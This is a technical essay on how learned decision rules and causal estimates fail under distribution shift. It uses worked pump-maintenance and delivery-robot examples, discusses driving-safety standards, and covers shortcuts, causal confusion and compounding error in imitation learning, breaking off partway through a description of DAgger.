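# Robustness of learned decision rules and causal inference under distribution shift in open-world systems

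## What changes after deployment, and why decisions depend on it

A learned decision rule, also called a policy, is a function fitted to past data that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. For example, one rule might schedule a pump's maintenance from its sensor readings, and another might determine when a car brakes. The training data come from particular machines, places and years, and conditions in use are usually different. A factory may take on heavier work, a robot may move to another building, or a vehicle may go through its first winter. Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution that produced the training data and the distribution in use.

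Choosing an action well also requires a causal estimate, an estimate of how the action would change an outcome. Like learned decision rules, causal estimates can fail when conditions change. A trial of maintenance on new machines, for example, may not show how much maintenance helps older ones. Both problems are worse in an open-world system, where nobody can list all the possible operating conditions before deployment.

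No method can handle distribution shift without assumptions. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* shows why with a classifier of cat and dog pictures. Suppose the distribution of pictures stays the same but every label flips, so that people now call cats dogs and dogs cats. Nobody could tell from the pictures alone that anything had changed. Anyone who wants a reliable system therefore has to state what may change and what must stay fixed, and then work out how far the decision depends on those assumptions.

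### Predictions, effects and decisions

In an invented example, a plant decides each year which of its pumps to service early. Without early service, 5% of lightly loaded pumps and 30% of heavily loaded pumps fail within the year. With early service, those rates fall to 4% and 12%. A failure costs $100,000 and a service costs $6,000.

Let X stand for what the plant observes before deciding (here, the load), A for the action (1 for service, 0 for none) and Y for the outcome (1 if the pump fails, 0 if not). A prediction estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome among pumps with input X under the plant's existing service decisions. A causal estimate compares Y(1) and Y(0), the outcomes the same pump would have with and without service, only one of which occurs. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation to separate the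 two tasks. The benefit of service at a given load is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], which is 1 percentage point for lightly loaded pumps and 18 points for heavily loaded ones. A decision rule π(X) assigns an action to each input. With these costs, the break-even benefit is 6 points, so service saves money when it prevents failure in more than 6 pumps out of 100.

Past records can make service look harmful even when it helps. Suppose the plant has 1,000 pumps, 200 of them heavily loaded, and its engineers have been servicing 90% of the heavily loaded pumps and 10% of the rest. Then 9.5% of serviced pumps fail, against 5.7% of unserviced ones. Load is a confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome. Comparing pumps of equal load recovers the true benefits of service, which are 18 percentage points for heavily loaded pumps and 1 point for the rest.

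That comparison depends on two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among pumps with the same recorded inputs, nothing else that affects failure also influenced which ones the engineers serviced. Overlap means that, at every input, a pump had some chance of being serviced and some chance of being left unserviced. If the engineers had serviced every heavily loaded pump, the plant would have no data from which to learn the 30%.

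A predictive model fitted to the same records would put the risk of a heavily loaded pump at 13.8%, because most of those pumps were serviced. If the plant then stopped servicing them, the risk would rise to 30% even though the pumps themselves had not changed. Liu, Raji and colleagues warn of this problem in public services, where an agency may train a risk model in one jurisdiction and use it in another with different interventions.

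The pumps at highest risk can also differ from those that benefit most from service. A few pumps with cracked casings that service cannot mend might fail 40% of the time without service and 38% with it. They would top any ranking by risk, but servicing them would lose money. *From algorithms to action* (2022) makes this argument about medical treatment, and adds that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not solve the problem, because it is causal. Ranking by predicted outcome can still be good enough in some cases. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) finds that it works about as well as ranking by effect when outcomes and effects are highly correlated, and can work better when outcomes are much easier to estimate. The pump example is such a case if the cracked pumps are excluded, because the remaining pumps that fail most also gain most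 from service.

### One decision in two plants

Now suppose the data come from plant 1, where 20% of pumps carry a heavy load, and the company applies the results in plant 2, where 60% do. Each pump would behave the same way in either plant. Servicing every pump lowers the failure rate from 10% to 5.6% in plant 1, a gain of 4.4 points, and from 20% to 8.8% in plant 2, a gain of 11.2 points. The break-even gain is 6 points, so servicing every pump is worthwhile in plant 2 but not in plant 1.

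| Expected cost per pump per year (thousand dollars) | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Service no pumps | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Service every pump | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Service only heavily loaded pumps | 7.6 | 12.8 |

A manager in plant 1 could run a perfect randomised trial of servicing every pump and correctly reject the idea, but applying that decision in plant 2 would cost another 5.2 thousand dollars per pump there. Servicing only heavily loaded pumps is the cheapest of the three rules in both plants. This rule takes account of load, which is an effect modifier, a variable whose value changes the size of the action's effect. Plant 2 could also have corrected the average benefit by weighting the benefits of 1 and 18 points by its own proportions of 40% and 60%, which is the simplest case of the transport formula in causal inference.

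Real maintenance has a similar structure. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 4,000 contracts in which a provider decides, before the contract starts, how often it will maintain a client's machine. The provider's past schedules followed an existing policy, so heavily maintained machines differed from lightly maintained ones. On average, schedules fitted to each machine cost 7% more than the ideal with a correction for this bias, and 11% more without it. A single schedule based on the average effect cost 24% more than the ideal. The results are partly simulated, because nobody can observe the same machine under several schedules. The researchers generated the failures and overhauls from the machines' real characteristics and gave each machine its own maintenance effect, so a single schedule was bound to do worse,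 though not necessarily by so much. Training and test machines also came from the same pool of contracts, so the study did not test the effect of a shift.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs, action and outcome factors into

P(X, A, Y) = P(X) × P(A | X) × P(Y | X, A).

P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(A | X) describes how past decision-makers chose actions, and P(Y | X, A) describes how the outcome depends on input and action. Deploying a new decision rule deliberately replaces P(A | X), but sometimes it also changes P(X) and P(Y | X, A). *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the hypothetical example of a lender who notices that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay more often and starts lending based on footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but they are no more creditworthy than before.

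Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y | X, A) stays the same ("covariate" is statisticians' term for an input). The move from plant 1 to plant 2 involves only covariate shift.

Conditional shift means that P(Y | X, A) itself changes. Many authors call it concept shift, or concept drift when it happens over time. If a supplier delivered poor seals and heavily loaded pumps failed at 26% after service instead of 12%, service would cut their failure rate by only 4 points, and the heavy-load rule would waste money in both plants. The rule stays right as long as service cuts the failure rate by more than 6 points for heavily loaded pumps and by less than 6 for lightly loaded ones. That threshold depends on costs. If a failure came to cost more than 600 thousand dollars, servicing lightly loaded pumps would also be worthwhile.

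In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. This assumption suits problems in which the outcome causes the input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating example, because diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak raises the number of sick people, but each sick person still shows the usual symptoms. A change in the overall failure rate is label shift only if P(X | Y) stays the same. Without service, plant 2 has twice the failure rate of plant 1, but the share of heavily loaded pumps among the failures also rises, from 60% to 90%, so P(X | Y) differs between the plants.

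Choosing the wrong assumption can lead to bad decisions. Suppose we know only that 60% of plant 2's pumps carry a heavy load. Under covariate shift, 20% of its unserviced pumps will fail. Under label shift, the same 60% would imply that all of them will. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, in its setting, covariate shift and label shift cannot be distinguished from data alone. Here, telling them apart requires the engineering knowledge that load causes failure, and not the reverse.

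Some kinds of shift can also be detected sooner than others. Staff at Plant 2 can count the heavily loaded pumps on the first day, but they have to wait for failures to learn whether those pumps fail at the old rates. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) makes the same distinction for decision rules in general, noting that inputs from the new setting are often available, so a shift confined to them can be estimated.

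The slower kind appears to be common in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained prediction models on census and traffic records from one US state or city and tested them on others. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of places, and in 87% of those pairs, a change in how the outcome depended on the inputs accounted for more than half of the loss. They suspect missing variables are the reason. An image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, while a row in a table leaves out a good deal. The 87% figure may not apply to machines, but maintenance records are also tables and have the same kind of missing information.

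### Importance weighting and support

When only the mix of inputs has changed, the old data can still serve after a correction. Importance weighting counts each training case in proportion to how much more common its inputs are in the target setting than in the training data:

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_train(x).

For plant 2, each heavily loaded pump from plant 1 gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each lightly loaded pump gets 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The weighted average benefit in plant 1's data is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 × 18 = 11.2 points, which is the correct figure for plant 2. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura, 2024) reviews the many uses of this method. When the inputs are dozens of sensor readings instead of one load category, the two distributions are unknown. A common approach is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and convert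 its output into weights. This requires inputs from the new setting but no outcomes.

Large weights make the result unreliable. If only 1% of plant 1's pumps ran under a heavy load, each of those pumps would get a weight of 60, and in a sample of 1,000 pumps, ten would account for 60% of the total weight. One chance failure among them would noticeably change the estimate. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) gives an example in which the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the training data cover a narrower part of the target population. Practitioners often cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it. Weighting does not correct for conditional shift, because it reuses the old failure rates unchanged.

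If plant 1 had no heavily loaded pumps, the formula would divide by zero. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of conditions that can occur under it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it exactly as the set of points around which every region, however small, has positive probability. They also prove that any relation between input and outcome outside the training support fits the training distribution equally well. A fitted model will still return a number for a pump under twice the highest load on record, but that number comes from the shape of the model, not from any observation. Actions can also fall outside the support. Once the plant follows the heavy-load rule strictly, unserviced heavily loaded pumps disappear from its records, and it can no longer check the 30% on which the rule depends.

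### What an open world adds

Everything so far assumes that someone can write down X. Standard machine learning goes further and assumes a closed world, in which all possible classes and distributions are known and fixed. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch argue that this assumption fails for automated driving on public roads. The surroundings have more characteristics and interactions than any specification can hold, and new ones appear after release. Which of them matter also depends on the car's design. Metal structures by the road matter for a car that steers by radar, while heat radiation may make no difference until the car has a heat sensor. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, similarly counted a situation as novel if it violated the explicit or implicit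 assumptions in an agent's model of the world, as *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) reports.

Some of this novelty consists of values outside the support, as when robotaxis entered flooded roads. Some is harder to see because it comes from variables that nobody recorded. If the pump company had never measured load, it would have seen unserviced pumps fail at 10% in one plant and 20% in the other for no apparent reason. The covariate shift in load would have appeared as a conditional shift. Whether a change counts as a covariate shift or a conditional shift therefore depends partly on what the system measures. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that when an unmeasured variable influences both inputs and outcome, a change in its distribution can produce covariate, label and conditional shift at once.

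An imperfect measurement lies in between. Suppose the plants infer load from a gauge that is right for 75% of pumps of either kind. In plant 1, pumps with a low reading gain 2.3 points from service, so leaving them alone is correct. In plant 2, a third of the pumps with a low reading are heavily loaded, so pumps with that reading gain 6.7 points and the plant should service them. The gauge is equally accurate in both plants and each pump responds to service as before, but a rule based on the reading fails in plant 2, where a rule based on the load would still work. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (2025) studies the case where the distribution of the true context changes and the decision-maker observes only a proxy for it.

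Measuring the missing variable can recover much of the lost accuracy. In the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a model trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. After the researchers added a variable for how well each person speaks English, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. The census already collected that variable, but a plant without a load gauge would have to suspect that load was the problem and then install one.

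## Stating which changes the system must withstand

A claim that a system is robust can be checked only if it includes what changes, by how much and when, and what performance is still acceptable. The rule of servicing only heavily loaded pumps still works in a plant with more of those pumps, but it fails if a supplier delivers poor seals.

### Five parts that can change

The pump plant makes one decision per pump per year. A robot makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation it faces next. Developers often train policies for such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to collect more reward. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of this process. The world is in a state s, the system receives an observation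 o and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the system receives a reward r. The joint distribution factors into

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′).

Each factor corresponds to a part that can change. The first factor matters separately only at the start of a run, because every later state follows from the one before it. The examples below use an invented robot that delivers parcels along pavements.

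| Part | What it determines | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The situation at the start of a run | The robot moves to a district with narrower pavements |
| Observation | What the system perceives in a given state | A repair leaves the camera tilted |
| Execution of the policy | Which action the trained policy selects | A cheaper chip rounds the policy's numbers |
| Dynamics | What happens after an action | Wet pavement lengthens the stopping distance |
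| Reward | How good an outcome counts as being | The operator starts to penalise late deliveries |

Under this taxonomy, a shift occurs only when one of these five mechanisms changes. Suppose obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The robot's observations change at every step, but no shift occurs until the rule changes, for example to two cells per step. The definition also excludes the mismatch that arises when a new policy leads to situations that are rare in data gathered under an old one. This mismatch can still cause errors, as when a plant has no records of heavily loaded pumps that went unserviced, so a developer needs to record it separately.

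Wibowo and colleagues also separate changes by when they happen. Some happen between training and use, as when a company trains a robot in one city and sends it to another. Others happen during operation, as when winter arrives. The same robot can face both. When the change comes before use, the main question is how well the trained policy performs straight away. If the policy keeps learning during operation, its recovery matters too, and the researchers propose a score for recovery.

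### Why the part and the change both need naming

To show that it matters which part changes, Wibowo and colleagues reorganised results from two published benchmarks. One set comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The benchmark's researchers trained a policy without noise using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, then added random noise to either the policy's observations or its actions. Each score is a return, the total reward over a run.

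| Standard deviation of the noise | Return with observation noise | Return with action noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

At a standard deviation of 0.10, observation noise cut the return by 84% and action noise cut it by 34%. A developer who tested only action noise would have missed the larger loss. But Wibowo and colleagues caution that equal standard deviations are not necessarily equally strong shifts. Sensor readings and motor commands are on different scales, and a real robot might have accurate sensors and unreliable motors. The table therefore doesn't show that observation shifts are worse in general. A better comparison would test each part at the noise levels expected in use.

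The ranking of training methods can also reverse depending on which part changes. PIE-G and SGQN, two methods for training policies from camera images, both succeeded nearly 90% of the time on tasks for a simulated robotic hand. When the colours in the scene changed a lot, PIE-G still succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. When the camera view changed a lot, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%. The colours belong to the starting state and the camera to observation, so a buyer who knew only that a method was "robust to visual change" could easily pick the wrong one.

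Naming the part that changes is still not enough, because the same part can change in different ways. In the benchmark's tests with the driving simulator CARLA, policies trained on highways then faced either different weather and lighting or a different road layout, with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. Wibowo and colleagues assign both changes to the starting state, because the simulator sets them at the beginning of a run. The returns below are for three of the seven methods tested, and the training figures are estimates read from published learning curves.

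| Method | Training | Mildly changed weather | Severely changed weather | Changed road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 90 | 98 | 22 | 3.3 |
| SRM | 92 | 90 | 45 | 13 |
| DrQ | 38 | 32 | 23 | 16 |

Of the seven methods, SVEA scored best in mildly changed weather but fifth on changed road layouts. DrQ scored worst in the mild weather and best on the new layouts, though its return of 16 there was still poor. A claim that SVEA withstands changes in the starting state would therefore be true for mild weather changes but badly wrong for roundabouts.

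Which part a change belongs to also depends on convention. Wibowo and colleagues count action noise as dynamics because the policy chooses the same action and the disturbance comes afterwards, although it sounds like a problem with executing the policy. They count a repainted background as starting state and a moving light as dynamics. Two engineers could reasonably classify the same change differently, so a claim should describe the change itself as well as name the part.

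Changes to the observation or the execution of the policy may get too little testing. Wibowo and colleagues classified the experiments in eleven studies of robustness and adaptation, and none of them made either change. They chose the studies as illustrations, not as a survey of the field, but the gap is still worrying for machines because small changes of this kind are routine. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) lists signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration among the ordinary reasons why conditions in use differ slightly from those in training.

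### Operating domains

Engineers of automated vehicles state the conditions in which a vehicle is permitted to operate in an "operational design domain". *Road Vehicles* (2023), published by the International Organization for Standardization as ISO 34503, sets out how to write one, mainly for vehicles that drive themselves only under limited conditions. The developer describes three groups of conditions: fixed scenery such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions such as weather and lighting, and moving elements such as traffic and the vehicle itself.

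Each limit has to be measurable. "Light rain" might mean less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can depend on each other, so a vehicle's top speed might be 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. They can also specify a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. A developer who lists a broad condition also accepts everything the standard places under it. If they list rainfall without a limit, they are claiming that the vehicle can handle a downpour.

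ISO 34503 distinguishes three sets of conditions: those a vehicle is designed for, those it will meet where the company plans to use it, and those around it at a given moment. If the planned area includes conditions outside the design, such as heavy rain, the developer needs measures to reduce the risk. While driving, the vehicle has to compare current conditions with the design limits early enough to slow down, hand over to a person or stop safely. Tests should therefore cover conditions within the design limits, at them and beyond them, for instance by checking that the vehicle does not start driving itself in rain it was not designed for.

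An operating domain written this way may leave out some of the five parts. The three main groups in ISO 34503 mostly describe the surroundings, and the standard covers the vehicle's internal condition in a non-binding annex. A new camera or a cheaper chip could change the policy's behaviour without changing anything in those groups. For a learned policy, the broader definition in ISO 21448, a related safety standard, is safer to follow because it explicitly includes the vehicle's sensing and computing capabilities.

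### Known and unknown hazards

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448; ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard on a highway. The standard distinguishes the weakness in the system, here poor recognition, from the triggering condition, the circumstances that led the system to misread the sign. The weakness can also be in the specification, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign. A separate series of standards, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and faulty software.

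Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. This gives four groups, and the developer's task is to shrink the two hazardous ones. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers can write specific tests, then improve the system or restrict where it operates. They cannot write specific tests for unknown scenarios, so they have to search for them and estimate the remaining risk, for example by requiring a long drive with no hazardous behaviour. A scenario becomes known when the developer thinks of it or encounters it, so one company may know about a flooded-road scenario that another has missed.

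One way to search for scenarios is to combine lists of driving environments, manoeuvres and events that lead to collisions, as recommended in *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022) by DGITM, the French government's transport directorate. Ten entries in each list would give 1,000 scenarios. DGITM wants engineers to carry every scenario into the risk analysis, even if they then mark it as implausible, so that none is dropped without a decision. European rules require manufacturers to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, not every possible one.

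These standards are still changing. As of December 2026, the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is current, but ISO has marked it for revision, and a second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. ISO 34503 remains in its first edition, from August 2023, and ISO lists no revision. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, mainly those based on machine learning. Its first edition, *Road vehicles* (2024), was published in December 2024 and is also due for revision. A developer who cites any of these standards should therefore give the edition.

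### One row of a shift register

Here, a shift register is a table with a row for each change the system must withstand. Suppose the delivery robot's developer trained it on dry pavement, where it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. On wet pavement, it may brake at only 1 metre per second squared. The robot travels at 2 metres per second and has to stop within 1 metre of starting to brake.

The stopping distance is v² / 2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At full speed the robot stops in 0.67 metres on dry pavement and in 2 metres on the wettest pavement, which is too far. It can keep its full speed as long as it can decelerate at 2 metres per second squared or more. If it can decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared, it has to slow to 1.4 metres per second.

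| Entry | Wet pavement |
|---|---|
| What changes | Dynamics: the robot brakes less strongly |
| When | Between training and use, and during a trip |
| Range | Deceleration from 1 to 3 metres per second squared |
| How the robot notices | A gentle test brake at the start of each trip and every two minutes, and another when its rain sensor gets wet |
| Response | At 2 or more, full speed; from 1 to 2, at most 1.4 metres per second; below 1, stop in a safe place and call an operator |
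| Test to pass | Stops within 1 metre at every deceleration tested across the range |

A tester can now disprove the claim "robust to rain" by measuring the robot's stopping distance on wet pavement. The row also reveals two weaknesses in the plan. A gentle test brake may not show how the wheels grip in an emergency stop, so the developer would have to check that it does. The robot could also cross from dry to wet pavement between two test brakes, without any rain to set off the sensor. It would then be travelling at full speed with a stopping distance of up to 2 metres. A more cautious developer might lower the normal speed to 1.4 metres per second everywhere and accept slower deliveries.

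Which quantity the developer limits also matters. A limit on rainfall would miss a freshly washed pavement, while a limit on deceleration covers that case along with wet leaves, worn brakes and other causes the developer may never have listed.

### What the list cannot cover

Even a long register covers only the quantities somebody thought to include. ISO 34503 acknowledges that no practical operating domain can list everything a vehicle may meet, and calls for a fallback when the vehicle leaves its domain. The vehicle must detect that it has left, so a flooded road triggers the fallback only if the developer set a limit that the flood exceeds and gave the vehicle a way to detect this. Training for the worst case has the same restriction, because the developer must first choose an uncertainty set, the collection of distributions on which the rule must perform well. Ullrich and colleagues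 describe such methods as protection against predefined changes.

The changes can also combine in far too many ways to try on a real pavement. Even ten rows with three levels each give 59,049 combinations. Testing several changes together saves time but makes failures harder to explain. In one robot-arm benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues review, PIE-G's return fell from about 436 in training to 305 with a new background. It fell to 175 when the researchers also added moving light and recoloured the arm, but the combined score does not show which addition caused the further drop.

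Two changes can cancel out in the system's sensor readings. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the correct side. Later, the agent starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so a monitor that only counted observations would raise no alarm. Once the agent moves, the mirrored movements can reveal the change. A developer can therefore add a row with no named cause, under which the robot stops whenever its movements differ by more than a set amount from what its commands should have produced.

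## How learned decision rules break in new conditions

A shift register lists the changes a system may encounter. To judge which changes will cause failures, an engineer also needs to know which inputs the decision rule relies on and what the rule does after a mistake. The six mechanisms below often overlap in real failures, but they have different causes and need different tests.

### Shortcuts

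A shortcut is a cue that accompanied the right answer in the training data without determining it. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, created one deliberately on a real robot arm. They recorded one task only from camera position A and another only from camera position B, then continued training π0 on both sets of recordings. π0 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When they swapped the camera positions, the arm often performed the task it had learned from that position instead of the one in the instruction, and it succeeded only 20% of the time. In training, the camera position had predicted the task perfectly, so the policy could succeed without using the instruction.

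Xing and colleagues measure the strength of such a link on a scale from 0 (knowing the camera position doesn't help predict the task) to 1 (the task can be predicted perfectly from the camera position). Suppose two equally large sets of recordings have no camera positions or tasks in common, and the two factors vary independently within each set. The strength of the link is then 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies (a measure of variety, in bits) of camera position and task in each of the two sets. With one position and one task per set, C is 0 and the strength is 1. With four equally common positions and four equally common tasks per set, C is 8 and the strength falls to 1/3.

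The same failure occurs even when nobody deliberately sets it up. Open X-Embodiment combines more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. When three policies trained on it were told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a drink can instead, which is a task from a different part of the collection.

Newer policies still rely on shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three of them on a coffee-making task, using familiar objects and positions in new combinations. One policy, GR00T-N1.6, grasped the correct object every time when the instruction said "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time when it said "red" or "blue". Choosing at random between the two objects would succeed 50% of the time, so 5% suggests that the policy was consistently following a wrong rule. According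 to the paper, it had learned to treat "red" as a command to move down.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have the same weakness. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 124 questions with misleading cues, such as a person who carries ski poles but is walking. The best model answered 37.9% correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, although the models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The researchers chose the questions from GPT-4o's errors, so the scores do not show how often such errors occur in normal use. Still, the other 14 models also did worse than guessing. Newer models may score higher.

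An engineer can test for a shortcut by changing the suspected cue while keeping the task the same. If moving the camera changes which task the robot performs, the policy is relying on camera position.

### Underspecification

Training data are underspecified when several rules fit them equally well but would behave differently elsewhere. Suppose every heavily loaded pump in plant 1 runs hot and no lightly loaded pump does. "Service the hot pumps" and "service the heavily loaded pumps" give the same decision for every pump on record, so no test on plant 1's data can tell them apart. In a hotter climate, lightly loaded pumps might run hot too. Servicing them under the temperature rule would cost $6,000 each to avoid an expected $1,000 in failures.

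A shortcut can be one result of underspecification, which is a broader problem. The rule that training produces may depend on the model's design, its random starting values or which cue is easier to learn.

World models that score equally under familiar conditions can perform very differently when conditions change. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, so a planner can try out actions in it before choosing one. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested several world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Two of them, LeWM and PLDM, each succeeded in 50.8% of trials under the usual conditions. When the researchers changed the agent's shape, LeWM fell to 26% and PLDM stayed at 52%. A new background colour reduced both to 6%. A likely reason is that the background hardly varied in training,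 so nothing in the data showed that it was irrelevant.

Maes and colleagues found that prediction errors were larger in less familiar conditions, but that the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Measuring prediction error would therefore not have given a reliable warning of failure.

Robot policies show a similar pattern. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, policies trained with three different recipes all scored 96% to 97% on a benchmark with fixed scenes. On another benchmark, with an unseen environment, they completed 3.7, 3.9 and 4.1 tasks out of five on average.

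An engineer can look for underspecification by training several versions of a rule and comparing their decisions on altered inputs. If the versions agree on the usual test but disagree on the altered inputs, the data fit more than one rule. Agreement on the altered inputs is weaker evidence that the data fit only one rule, because every version may have learned the same shortcut.

### Causal confusion in imitation

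In imitation learning, a policy learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. Causal confusion occurs when the policy treats a consequence of the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the light can learn to brake only when the light is already on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well, but when it controls the car, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing triggers it to start braking.

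A rule that repeats the driver's previous action can score very well in an ordinary test because experts seldom change what they are doing. Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps and the driver brakes five times, for 20 steps each. The rule is wrong only at the 10 steps where braking starts or ends, so it is 99% accurate. But a car that follows this rule and starts out without braking will never brake.

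De Haan and colleagues tested the problem on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. One policy received the expert's previous action as an extra input. On the control tasks, a comparison policy received random noise instead, and in the games it saw the unaltered screen. Both policies learned from the same demonstrations with the same type of network and predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison policy approached the expert's performance. The policy given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison policy but scored worse when it played.

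They also report results from an earlier study in which Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in a realistic video game, with or without a record of the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen expert data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

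An engineer who chose between these policies by prediction error would have picked the one that drove worse. Causal confusion typically shows up as better prediction but worse control after an input is added.

De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as the remedy. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then ran it with different subsets hidden and kept the choice that earned the most reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of runs were enough to find the true causes. However, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers had added the misleading input to these tests themselves. The method also worked less well when each input mixed causes with irrelevant information, as a camera's pixels do.

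Later work shows that some policies copy the previous action, while others make too little use of past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well the previous action alone predicts the next one, both for the expert and for the policy. Older policies, which output a single best estimate, were more predictable than the expert, as copying would suggest. Diffusion policies, a newer type that generates actions by gradually removing noise, were much less predictable than the expert, so they were making too little use of past actions.

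Giving a policy a long history can still be risky. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on four real two-armed robot tasks that require memory, such as tracking which drawers the robot has searched. They compared three inputs: the current images alone, a series of past images, and the current images plus a few key moments selected by a vision-language model.

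| Success rate | Current images | Past images | Key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers | 11% | 0% | 33% |
| Adding two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Replacing a mug | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Sorting and restacking a puzzle | 7% | 21% | 56% |

Adding past images lowered the success rate on two of the four tasks, even though all four require memory. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations contain only a few of them. In a simulated task of entering a password, they also trained the policy to track how many buttons it had pressed, which the task requires. The policy tracked the count better on the expert's recordings, but its success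 rate fell from 56% to 19%.

A policy that receives no history as input can still be misled by the result of an earlier action. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, every demonstration of packing a meal began with two burgers on the table. The operator packed one burger and then the fries, so a single burger was left on the table only after the first step was finished. When a test began with only one burger, the policies skipped it and went straight to the fries.

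### Compounding error and expert corrections

An imitation policy can fail even if it relies on the right inputs. A small mistake can take it to a situation the expert never entered, where it has less relevant training data and is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

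Suppose a policy that imitates an expert chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured on the situations the expert visited. The task has T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake and can incur the maximum loss on every remaining step. It can make that mistake at any of the T steps, and the mistake affects at most T steps, so the expected extra loss is at most εT².

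With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, this bound is 100. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected cost would be εT, or 0.1. For a policy that never recovers, the exact expected cost is about 48, because the first mistake usually comes partway through the run. The bound is a worst-case limit, and the expected cost can be lower on tasks that allow recovery, such as driving in a wide lane, where a car that drifts slightly can usually steer back.

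Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
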